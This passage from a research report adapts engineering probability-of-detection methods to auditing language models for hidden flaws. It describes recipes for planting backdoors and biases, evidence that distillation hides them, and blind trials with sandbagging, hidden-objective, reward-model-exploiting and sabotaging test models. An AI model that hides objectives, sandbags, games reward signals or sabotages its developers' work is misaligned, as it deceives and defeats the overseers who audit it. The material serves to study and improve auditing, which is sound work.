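This is the counting formula with a different rate for each prompt and a perfect grader. Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how large the highest probabilities will be as n grows. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. Under extreme value theory, the upper end of this plot should often be close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

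In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and under a straight-line extrapolation it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast probability is about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. They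 drew both sets of prompts from the same source, so the test did not cover changes in how people use a model.

Schwarzer and Niekum later found a serious weakness in such forecasts (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026). They scored real WildChat prompts marked as toxic by the probability that the answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show that this happens whenever the evaluation set lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt that users will send, because the forecast can only extend a trend among the kinds of prompt in that set. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. By the counting formula, an evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

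Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password. Without safeguards in the training, the forecast still improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Even when the training works, the forecast applies to the retrained model, so an auditor could not use it to assess a model as delivered. All these forecasts also can only estimate the size of a flaw that someone has already named and can score, whereas a detection curve gives the chance of finding an unknown one.

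### Detecting a change from an earlier model

An auditor who has a trusted earlier version can instead test whether behaviour has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give both versions the same prompts and score each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test tracks a quantity called wealth, which starts at 1 and grows when a small neural network correctly predicts how the two sets of scores differ. The auditor declares a change when wealth reaches 20. If behaviour hasn't changed, the chance of wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. The auditor can also set a tolerance, which extends the 5% limit to any change that leaves the two distributions of scores less than a chosen distance apart.

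The researchers gradually removed the safety training from three models, saving ten versions of each. For Llama 3, they ran the test 48 times on each version, with up to 2,000 samples. The test detected even the smallest changes nearly 80% of the time and needed fewer samples to detect larger ones. False alarms stayed below 5%. Plotting these results against distance gives a measured detection curve with a controlled false alarm rate, but the curve is for changes in overall toxicity rather than hidden flaws.

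Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. This limit comes from the test's distance measure, because a flaw that alters a share p of answers can move the distance by less than p. The payments flaw would move it by less than 0.00008, while the smallest non-zero tolerance in the toxicity experiments was 0.0038.

Changes in a model's internals may be detectable without the trigger. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and compare the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens with those recorded earlier. They tested this on 290 altered models, with changes that varied in size by powers of two, and could detect a single step of finetuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. But the method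 can detect only that something has changed, so it also flags harmless updates. The graded changes did not include planted backdoors, and all the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights.

### Combining calculation with trials

Engineers face a similar choice between calculating a detection curve and measuring it. In model-assisted POD, they identify what affects the inspection signal, assign a probability distribution to each factor, run many simulated inspections and fit a curve to the results. *Model Assisted Probability of Detection curves* applies this method to worn steam-generator tubes in French nuclear plants. From 100 simulations, each taking several hours, it obtains an a90 of about 0.30 mm and an a90/95 of about 0.31 mm. The narrow gap between these values reflects the limited number of runs, but not errors in the simulator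 or in the assumed distributions, which came partly from expert reports.

Xia and colleagues checked their X-ray simulator against physical measurements, and the two agreed to within about 2% in a representative case. They still had people inspect the simulated images, because the simulator doesn't model human judgement. This proved important because inspectors missed far more cracks when they could adjust the display themselves, and the researchers had to repeat the viewings with fixed settings.

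For AI audits, the counting formula can serve as the simulator, and a trial with test models can measure the grader. Suppose the formula predicts 90% detection for flaws with an overall rate of 0.11%, but auditors find only 60% of them. Solving for s gives 0.40, which raises a90 to 0.28%. With the same s, the formula predicts 94% detection for flaws three times as common. If auditors still find only about 60% of those, they probably cannot recognise some flaws at all, in which case a larger sample would not help.

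## Building test models with known flaws

Engineers who make cracked specimens have learned that an artificial flaw can be easier to find than a real one of the same size.

### Notches, grown cracks and etched panels

The simplest artificial flaw is a notch, which a workshop can cut to an exact size with an electrical discharge. In *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023) instead recommend fatigue cracks, which a workshop grows by loading the metal repeatedly. These vary much as real cracks do. Cracks formed in service would be better still, but there are rarely enough that can be measured independently. A materials engineer should therefore confirm that the grown cracks either resemble natural ones or are harder to find.

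Grown cracks can also mislead, because the way they are made affects how easy they are to find. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) examines the 1973 trial, analysed by Bishop, behind some of the agency's standard flaw sizes. Five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 fatigue cracks in 164 aluminium specimens, using penetrant, X-rays, ultrasound or eddy currents. Two contractors had grown the cracks by bending the metal, stretching it, or both. Bending tended to leave cracks more open, and so easier to find, than stretching did. No record survives of the loads the contractors used.

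The contractors then etched the specimens, removing up to 0.002 inches (0.05 mm) of metal, after which many of the cracks were visible to the eye. NASA requires a much lighter etch before penetrant inspection and none before X-ray or eddy-current inspection. The trial's cracks were probably easier to find with those last two methods than cracks in flight hardware are.

The cracks were also poorly distributed in size, apparently because one set had to serve all four methods. For X-rays, the set had too many small cracks and too few large ones to locate the 90% point well. For the other methods, many cracks were so large that finding them added little information. The trial included no unflawed specimens, so nobody could estimate a false alarm rate.

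Bishop's analysis made the results look even better. For each inspector, Bishop sorted the cracks by size and, starting from the largest, formed the biggest group with few enough misses to support 90% detection with 95% confidence. The smallest crack in that group became the inspector's a90/95. One eddy-current group included cracks from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep, so detecting cracks up to ten times deeper counted as evidence that the inspector could detect the shallowest. When Parker and colleagues fitted modern detection curves to the same data, the average a90/95 for eddy-current inspectors rose from 0.021 to 0.034 inches. For ultrasound, where Bishop measured crack size by area, the average more than tripled.

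In the reanalysis, an estimated 50% or so of qualified inspectors could reliably find flaws of the standard X-ray size, and 17% could do so for one of the eddy-current sizes. Engineers had believed the share was 95% for all the standard sizes. The eddy-current estimate is based on only four inspectors and may be too low. One penetrant size does reach 95%, but only because Bishop miscalculated a square root, which more than doubled the crack area and roughly cancelled out the optimism of the method.

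### How experimenters plant a flaw

Test models can have the same problem as the etched panels, because the training that plants a flaw can also expose it. Experimenters usually start with a finished chat model and use one of four methods to plant the flaw.

The most direct method is to train the model on demonstrations of the flaw. The experimenter collects prompts that contain the trigger, writes responses that show the flaw, and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. The data also need counterexamples, or the model may learn to show the flaw even without the trigger. For each bias in their medical models, Wang and colleagues generated 1,500 questions with the trigger and 500 about a different kind of patient, for which the model was trained to give the clinically correct answer. In half of the trigger questions, the biased answer was also clinically correct.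 The model could have learned medicine instead of the bias if that answer had always been correct, and would have lost too much medical accuracy if it had always been wrong.

To build in a flaw with synthetic documents, the experimenter has another language model write news articles, advertisements or résumés that mention the flaw as a fact, then trains the test model to predict their text. The training includes no demonstrations of the flaw. One widely used test model learned false facts about baking this way, including that cakes need frozen butter and an oven at 450 degrees.

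Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that shows the flaw and one that doesn't. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the flawed response relative to the other. This ratio can rise even when the model becomes less likely to give either response, for example if the flawed one falls from 10% to 1% and the other from 10% to 0.01%. Wang and colleagues prevented this by also rewarding the absolute probability of the flawed response. Without this added reward, their models showed the age bias in 17% of trigger questions instead of 63%, and 43% of responses contained no readable answer.

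The fourth recipe mixes the flaw into ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo2-1B, a small model whose training data are public. They changed part of the original data to favour the flaw by swapping which response was preferred, rewriting responses or adding new pairs. They wanted to approximate the data that developers would have had if the flaw had arisen naturally. Of the four recipes, this one comes closest to reproducing how a flaw develops in practice, but it takes more computation and requires the original data.

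Experimenters can also copy a flaw from one model to another by distillation, in which a clean "student" model trains on the responses of a flawed "teacher". The student never trains on the data that introduced the flaw into the teacher.

### Traces of the planting process

Narrow training, in which every example concerns the flaw, can leave marks unrelated to the trigger. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They fed 10,000 unrelated texts to each test model and to the model it was trained from, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens. They translated this average into words and also added it to the test model's activations as it generated text.

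The subject of the training often appeared in the results. When the researchers asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a clean joke and added the difference, it wrote about tripling the risk to make returns. An AI agent given these results identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

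Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a concept that all the training examples share. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their training data but better at predicting unrelated text. Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the flaw harder to plant.

The traces also appear in what the models write. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a test model and its original assign to possible next words. The method recovered baking terms from the cake model, and "cats" and "kitten" from a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers.

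Some models reveal that their flaws were planted, even without any comparison. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) describes *AuditBench* models that had learned their flaws from documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional maker. In a sample of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as documented fact. Multiplying the three shares suggests about 3% of all completions revealed the flaw in response to an unrelated prompt. By the counting formula, an auditor who read 100 completions would have about a 95% chance of seeing such a leak, however rare the flaw's trigger was.

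These figures come from the benchmark's Qwen models. One of its developers replied that the core results used Llama models, and that a special training format probably explains why the Qwen models also reason badly. Another commenter thought most of Arcadia Alignment's evidence of damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours were too obvious for a hard test of auditing. In a trial with such models, the auditors' a90 would partly measure how well they notice leaked training data, which a naturally arising flaw wouldn't leave behind.

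### Equal expression, unequal detectability

If expression rate alone determined how easily tools detect a flaw, the training recipe wouldn't matter among models with the same rate. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless flaws: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, and mentioning submarines in military conversations.

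They planted each flaw using seven training recipes. One was the integrated preference training described above. The other six used demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. They repeated this on a second small model, Gemma 3 1B, and added some variants, which gave 61 trained models. They also distilled another 96 models. Most of these learned from the trained models, and the rest learned from models that showed a flaw only because they were instructed to.

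The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same flaw showed it about equally often. On fresh prompts, nearly all the trained models showed the flaw at a rate within six percentage points of the one with integrated training. Without the trigger, the flaw appeared in 0.14% of responses on average. An AI investigator given only ordinary outputs could identify almost none of the flaws. The exceptions were the submarine models trained on documents, which the researchers left out of the main results.

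They then applied four white-box tools, using prompts unrelated to the flaws. The main tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator who didn't know the flaw used the oracle's answers to guess it, and a judge graded the guess.

| How the model got its flaw | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained models, all recipes | 41.1% |
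| Integrated preference training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from trained teachers, all recipes | 16.3% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

These differences are large compared with the effect a change in flaw size might have. Suppose success follows the cumulative normal curve used earlier, and a tenfold rise in expression rate shifts success up that curve by one standard deviation (an invented slope). The drop from 41.1% to 16.3% would then equal the effect of making the flaw nearly six times rarer. Both groups showed their flaws at about the same rate, so their flaws would count as equally large on a curve plotted against expression rate.

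There also seems to be no simple way to correct for the recipe. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest success with oracles and activation steering for every flaw and both original models, but the ranking of the other recipes varied by flaw. Adding unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues had found to hide a flaw reliably, lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Even with the same flaw and recipe, submarine models trained on synthetic data were harder to read than those trained on data from existing sources. Shuffling the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only on the cake models.

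Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distillation hides flaws because student models don't inherit the unnatural style of the original training data. They recommend distilled models as cheap, hard test cases, but these may not be realistic. Distillation could make a flaw less visible than one that arises by accident in a developer's own training, and the measured a90 would then be too pessimistic. Nobody yet has enough naturally arising flaws to check this.

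The study also can't be used to estimate the slope of a detection curve, because the researchers matched expression rates within each flaw but, as they acknowledge, did not vary them. Flaws with higher expression rates tended to be easier to read, but they also differed in kind. The researchers propose training each flaw at several matched rates to separate the two effects. The models have only about a billion parameters and their flaws are harmless, so the size of the effect in large models with dangerous flaws is unknown.

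### Checking the rest of the model

An experimenter who checks only the expression rate can also miss damage to the rest of the model. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two of the cake models each stated the false facts in 71% of responses, but one chatted normally while the other kept repeating itself.

They propose three requirements:

- **The flaw appears when it should.** The model shows it often with the trigger and rarely without.
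- **The model keeps its abilities.** Standard tests of knowledge and conversation, and of any specialist field, give scores close to the original model's.
- **Its outputs look natural.** A judge who has seen samples of both models' reasoning can't tell which model wrote a new one, and the activations don't give away the subject of the training.

Arcadia Alignment draws a related distinction between a flaw that plausible training could produce and a model that otherwise behaves like a plausible product. The second is easier to check, and most of these requirements cover it.

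Failing the requirements can change the result of an audit. Wang and colleagues studied a published set of models with a hidden rule for deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The developers had trained the models to answer only yes or no, and when Wang and colleagues asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reason. An auditor might mistake this for concealment, but the training had damaged the model's ability to explain itself. After the researchers retrained 80 of these models with preference pairs, the models reasoned and conversed much more like the original.

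Flaws can be easier or harder to detect in damaged models. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Among the medical models with the race bias, a similar tool revealed more of the bias in those with higher medical accuracy. Among those with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation. These are only correlations, but they give no reason to assume that tests on damaged models will underestimate how reliably audits detect flaws.

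Preference training preserved the medical models' abilities better than training on demonstrations did. Wang and colleagues also advise against mixing in general chat data, because it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. This conflicts with the advice of Minder and colleagues, who propose mixing as a remedy for readable traces in a model's activations, but the medical models had almost no such traces to begin with. For each flaw, an experimenter can measure the traces first to decide whether mixing is needed, and recheck the model's reasoning if it is.

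### Making the same flaw in several sizes

A detection curve needs the same flaw at many sizes. For hit-or-miss trials, Parker and colleagues recommend sizes ranging from flaws that inspectors find about 3% of the time to flaws they find about 97% of the time, with between 30% and 50% of inspections ending in a miss. They add that a smaller set of flaws with well-chosen sizes can be more informative than a larger set with badly chosen ones.

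In principle, experimenters can already control expression rate. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data to make rates equal, and the same adjustments could make them unequal. Only 105 of the 288 medical models that Wang and colleagues trained directly met their thresholds for a well-planted flaw. Some of the other 183 could serve as test models with smaller flaws, provided that they write coherently and show the bias only with its trigger.

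Blending weights could be a cheaper way to produce a graded series. Wang and colleagues used it to restore the natural behaviour of their medical models:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

The model has the full flaw at q = 1 and is the original at q = 0, so one training run can produce any number of intermediate models by varying q. But the expression rate doesn't fall in proportion to q. The age-bias model, for example, showed its bias as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1.

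A simple calculation shows why this can happen. A language model scores each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities with an S-shaped function. Suppose the biased answer's score exceeds the ordinary answer's by 6q − 2 on one question.

| Share of the change kept (q) | Difference in scores | Probability of the biased answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 83% |
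| 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 0 | −2.0 | 12% |

Removing the first fifth of the change lowers the expression rate by 4 percentage points, while reducing q from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers it by 29. In a real model, the difference in scores may also change unevenly, because the altered weights in different layers interact. Experimenters should therefore try several values of q, measure the expression rate of each blend, and label the models with the measured rates.

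Blending also can't bring a flaw's rate below that of the original model, which already chose the aggressive treatment for 30% of young patients. The gender bias is better suited to making small flaws, because the original model showed it only 4% of the time. Blending leaves the trigger unchanged, so an experimenter who wants a flaw with an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations would usually have to train a new model with a narrower trigger, such as requests for payment code instead of requests for any code.

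Blending also complicates tests of white-box tools. Lowering q from 1 to 0.8 shrinks the change to the weights by a fifth but leaves behaviour the same. If a tool's signal shrinks with that change, the blended flaw will be harder to detect than the original, even at the same expression rate. Blends of one model share any accidents of its training, so five blends provide less information than five separately trained models.

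### A specification for the test set

A set of test models for one flaw might use four recipes: demonstrations, documents, integrated preference training, and distillation from a preference-trained teacher. Training three separate models for each combination of recipe and expression rate, with five rates, would give 60 flawed models, enough for a hit-or-miss trial. If the experimenters instead blended each series of five rates from one finished model, they would need only 12 finished models, but the analysis would have to treat each series as a group.

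They should choose the five rates after a small pilot audit, since nobody knows in advance where the curve rises. One set of sizes may not suit both black-box and white-box audits, just as one set of cracks did not suit both X-rays and penetrant. They should then measure each model's expression rate on prompts not used in its training. Estimating a rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 responses. Repeating the measurements without the trigger and running the tests of ability and naturalness would identify models that need retraining.

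The clean controls should be trained with the same recipes as the flawed models, on the same amount and style of data, but without the flaw. Kane and colleagues gave each of their five test models its own control and measured the flaw as the difference between the model and its control. An untouched original model is a poor substitute because training changes a model detectably even when it adds no flaw. When Wang and colleagues trained models on general chat data alone, their judge could tell those models' reasoning from the original's about as easily as it could for flawed models trained with the same chat data. If all the controls were untouched originals, an auditor could score perfectly by flagging every model that showed signs of extra training.

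Experimenters should add naturally arising flaws as a check where they are available, even if there are too few to fit a curve. Candidates include the calculator hacking that OpenAI found in its own model and Qwen3.6's false claims to have run code. Experimenters can also fit the curve to three of the recipes and see how well it predicts detection for the fourth. If the prediction fails, they have little reason to trust the curve for naturally arising flaws.

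## Running a blind detection trial

In a detection trial, experimenters give auditors a mixture of flawed models and clean controls and count how many of the flaws the auditors find. The experimenters have to set the rules before the first audit starts, because changing them after seeing the results can make almost any audit look reliable.

### Setting up the trial

The first step is to fix the audit procedure. The Department of Defense expects inspectors to work as they do in production, with the same settings and the same criteria for rejecting a part, and warns against a procedure "tuned" to get a high score. Anyone who later changes the settings has to run another trial to show the effect. For an AI audit, the fixed procedure includes the version of the auditing agent, its instructions, tools and computing budget, and the qualifications of the people involved. An auditing agent built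 on a new model is a new inspection system, so an a90 measured with the old one may no longer apply.

Auditors can practise on a few spare models before the trial. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The researchers first ran a practice game with simpler models, which let them check how they handed the models over and whether information leaked between the teams.

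The experimenters then choose the flaws and their sizes, and check that each flaw is really there. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models and used only the 7 that passed. Under criteria set in advance, a model had to show its flaw in more than 50% of responses to trigger prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase over the original model's rate had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. A trial that included the other six could have penalized auditors for missing flaws that the models hardly showed. Measuring a detection curve also requires small flaws, so the test models can't all meet a 50% threshold. Experimenters need only show that each model's rate clearly exceeds its control's.

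A trial needs clean models as controls so that auditors can't score well by calling every model flawed. The Department of Defense recommends at least three times as many unflawed inspection sites as flawed ones. One piece of metal can contain many sites, as long as what an inspector learns about one reveals nothing about the others. In an open-ended audit, the whole model is a single site, so a trial with 60 flawed models would need at least 180 clean ones to meet this ratio. Narrower audits need fewer entirely clean models because models with other flaws can also serve as controls. For example, a model with a flattery flaw can be a control in an audit that checks only for code sabotage.

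Inspectors in a crack-detection trial may know which way the cracks could run, but not whether a particular specimen has one. Auditors of AI models can know what general kind of flaw to look for, if they would know this in a real audit. They shouldn't know how many models are flawed, because an auditor who knows that three of five are flawed and has found three can clear the other two without examining them.

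The Department of Defense also warns against letting inspectors become familiar with the specimens. An AI auditor can become familiar with a published test model through its training data. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) avoided this in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* by choosing an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ended before *AuditBench* came out. Trials with newer auditors need unpublished flaws.

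The last step before the audits begin is to decide how much time and access the auditors get. Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors 160 person-hours for the first phase of the main game, when they could not train the models, and another 80 for a second phase, when they could. The hours counted only from when the auditors received the models, so they could prepare their methods beforehand. Any detection rate from such a trial applies only to the time and access allowed. The auditors should take the models in random order, and if a run crashes, they should repeat it in full instead of dropping it from the results.

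### Deciding what counts as a find

An auditor examining the model that writes vulnerable payment code might report only that "something is wrong with its coding", or might identify the vulnerabilities and the requests that trigger them. The first report may be enough to delay a release, but developers need the second to repair the model or judge how dangerous it is. A trial should score alarms and identifications separately, which gives two detection curves. The identification curve can't be higher than the alarm curve, and the gap between them may be large.

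Taylor and colleagues set thresholds for alarms in advance. To win, the auditors had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, so an estimate of 70% counted against them in either case. They also had to identify the tests on which each model was underperforming and support every accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

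*Research sabotage in ML codebases*, a LessWrong post about auditing machine-learning code for deliberate sabotage, shows why a trial needs a firm standard for what counts as a find. In the discussion, one of the researchers explains that it was often easier to spot something suspicious than to decide whether it was intentional or an honest mistake. One AI auditor, Gemini 3.1, flagged nearly everything it saw, so it would have had an almost perfect detection rate if any alarm had counted as a find.

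Allowing several guesses also inflates the rate. Suppose an auditor's first guess is right for 40% of models, and each later guess has a 10% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were wrong. With five guesses, the success rate is:

1 − 0.6 × 0.9⁴ = 61%

Extra guesses have raised the score by half without making the auditor any better at auditing. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* and picked at random would be right 7% of the time with one guess and 36% with five. Experimenters who want to allow several guesses can ask auditors to rank them by confidence, then report the success rate for the first guess alongside the rate for all five.

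Auditors must also be able to report that they found no flaw. Prasanna and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three randomly chosen answers from a test model to questions about its goals or behaviour, and asked it to either describe a hidden flaw or conclude that there was none. Claude received no list of possible flaws. A separate AI judge, which had been told the real flaw, then graded the description. With the most direct questions, the auditor identified at least the topic of the flaw in 38% of attempts. This standard is lenient, since it requires more than detecting that a flaw exists but less than fully identifying it.

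A grader who knows the flaw may read it into a vague description. Prasanna and colleagues found a similar problem when measuring how often models confessed. They trained a model on answers from a model with no planted flaw, then had a judge score its answers against each of the 14 flaws. For 12 of the flaws, at most 1.5% of answers counted as confessions. For the other two, up to 16.5% did, because a model pressed to name a hidden goal often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. Experimenters can measure this leniency by sometimes giving the grader the wrong flaw to compare with an auditor's report. If the grader accepts 10% of these mismatched pairs, some of the detections counted in the trial are probably lucky matches too.

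### How many models a trial needs

Suppose auditors examine n models, each with a separately planted flaw of the same size, and find every flaw. If the probability of detecting each flaw is p, the chance of finding them all is pⁿ. The experimenter can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%, so the lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/n).

To show that detection is at least 90%, the auditors need to find 29 flaws out of 29:

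0.9²⁸ = 5.2%, but 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%

NASA accepts this as one way for an inspector to qualify for special inspections of critical metal parts, according to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021). If auditors flag none of the clean controls, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate.

| Number of models | Detection rate if auditors find every flaw | False alarm rate if they flag no control |
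|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% | At most 95% |
| 2 | At least 22% | At most 78% |
| 3 | At least 37% | At most 63% |
| 10 | At least 74% | At most 26% |
| 29 | At least 90% | At most 10% |
| 59 | At least 95% | At most 5% |

The 29-model test is hard to pass. An audit that finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, and even one that finds 99% fails a quarter of the time. Experimenters can allow for one miss by planning a trial of 46 models, since an audit with 90% detection has only a 4.8% chance of missing at most one. But they have to choose between the two designs beforehand. If they start with 29 models and add 17 only after a single miss, an audit with exactly 90% detection has a 7.2% chance of passing, which exceeds the 5% allowed.

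Passing the test shows that the audit reliably finds flaws of one size, but not how much smaller a flaw could be before detection becomes less reliable. Measuring that requires testing flaws of various sizes and fitting a curve to the results, which the next section covers. The usual minimum of 60 flawed specimens for a hit-or-miss trial was based only on experience until Annis and Gandossi (2012) tested it with simulations in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*. With 30 or 45 specimens, the fitting procedure sometimes failed or produced a nonsensical curve, such as one on which larger cracks were harder to find. Increasing the number from 60 to 90 was often worthwhile, but further increases brought little benefit for their cost.

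The sizes of the flaws can matter as much as their number. In a simulated inspection by Annis and Gandossi with a true a90 of 0.264 (in arbitrary units), 60 cracks spread evenly around the middle of the curve gave an a90/95 of 0.314. Making all 60 cracks smaller than the size that inspectors find half the time raised a90/95 to 0.392. Making them all larger gave 0.313, but the lower part of the curve became much less certain. Experimenters who don't know where the curve rises for an AI audit should therefore err towards flaws that are too large. They should also include a few very large ones, because some inspections miss a share of flaws at every size, and only large flaws can reveal this.

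NASA's small-sample alternative needs as few as ten flawed specimens, all with flaws of one size, and 40 readings from unflawed material. It works only for inspections that produce a numerical signal. Suppose an auditing agent gives each model a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Forty clean controls average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and ten flawed models average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The method moves from each average towards the other by a multiple of the standard deviation that allows for the small sample, about 2.94 for the controls and 2.36 for the flawed models:

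- Controls: 20 + 2.94 × 5 = 34.7. With the alarm threshold here or higher, the false alarm rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence.
- Flawed models: 60 − 2.36 × 10 = 36.4. With the threshold here or lower, detection is at least 90%, with 95% confidence.

A threshold of 35 or 36 meets both requirements. If the first number had been higher than the second, no threshold would have worked and the audit would have failed.

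The saving depends on assuming that both sets of scores, or some transformation such as their logarithms, are normally distributed. Koshti and colleagues say that the method is invalid otherwise, and that ten specimens are too few to check the assumption reliably. Engineers can support the assumption with the physics of the probe and larger sets of earlier data. AI auditors' scores have no such support, and some clearly violate the assumption. Gemini 3.1 often gave probabilities above 90% or below 20% in the code audits, even though its instructions asked for better calibration. The hit-or-miss designs are safer until someone has studied how these scores are distributed.

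### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known blind audit of a language model, a game run at Anthropic. It involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Finally, they trained it to hide this objective.

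Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was or how the researchers had trained it. They first had about a day to look for any concerning behaviour. They would then learn that the model had an odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and would have to explain the cause and list related behaviours. A report counted as correct if it attributed the habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and identified more than 90% of the 52 errors.

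| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | No | More than 70 |

Sparse autoencoders are interpretability tools that break a model's activations into features that people can often understand. Team 1's only active member entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase based on the game's instructions. This activated a feature linked to the invented documents. Team 2 reached the same documents through a longer series of features and prompts. Team 3 never used its access to the weights. It wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, which got the model to mention reward models and a fictional Oxford study. The team planned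 to search the training data for those terms, but first searched for the names of two fictional people mentioned in a single training example, which led it to one of the documents. Team 4 had no data to search, never found the cause, and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

The game met several requirements of a good trial. A strict barrier separated the teams from the people who trained the model, and the standard for success was demanding. The researchers also checked beforehand that the flaw could be found. When they asked the model directly about the fictional study, it listed all 52 errors. But the people who trained the model also graded the reports. There was also no clean control, so nobody knows what the teams would have reported about a model without the flaw.

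The "three of four teams" result is also less solid than it sounds. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but one of its members, in New York, found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the members in California were awake. The researchers then split the team, putting this member and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1 and everyone else in Team 2. Under the original plan, the result would have been two of three teams.

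If the three teams with training data count as independent and representative, their results support a lower bound of 37% on the chance that another such team would find this flaw. The game tested only one flaw, so the lower bound on the chance of finding other flaws is 5%. Team 4's failure is just as inconclusive, because one miss in one attempt is compatible with a 95% chance of success for teams with the same access. Team 4's researchers also came from outside Anthropic, so access was not the only difference.

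The successful teams may have found the flaw unusually easily because they had access to training data that explained it. One of the collections they received held 4.5 million texts, about 450 of which were the invented documents, and finding one of these was enough to solve the game. The data behind a naturally arising flaw would seldom contain such an explanation.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

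A trial that Anthropic reported in January 2026 included two benign models as controls. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model, and described the results in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. All five models in the trial came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic. The controls were that version itself and a copy trained further on documents derived from the principles Anthropic sets for Claude.

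To make the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, removed the instructions from the transcripts and then trained on them. They told the model to do as much damage as possible for one saboteur and to sabotage subtly for the other two, but those two also learned to commit some blatant acts. None of the three learned to evade an audit.

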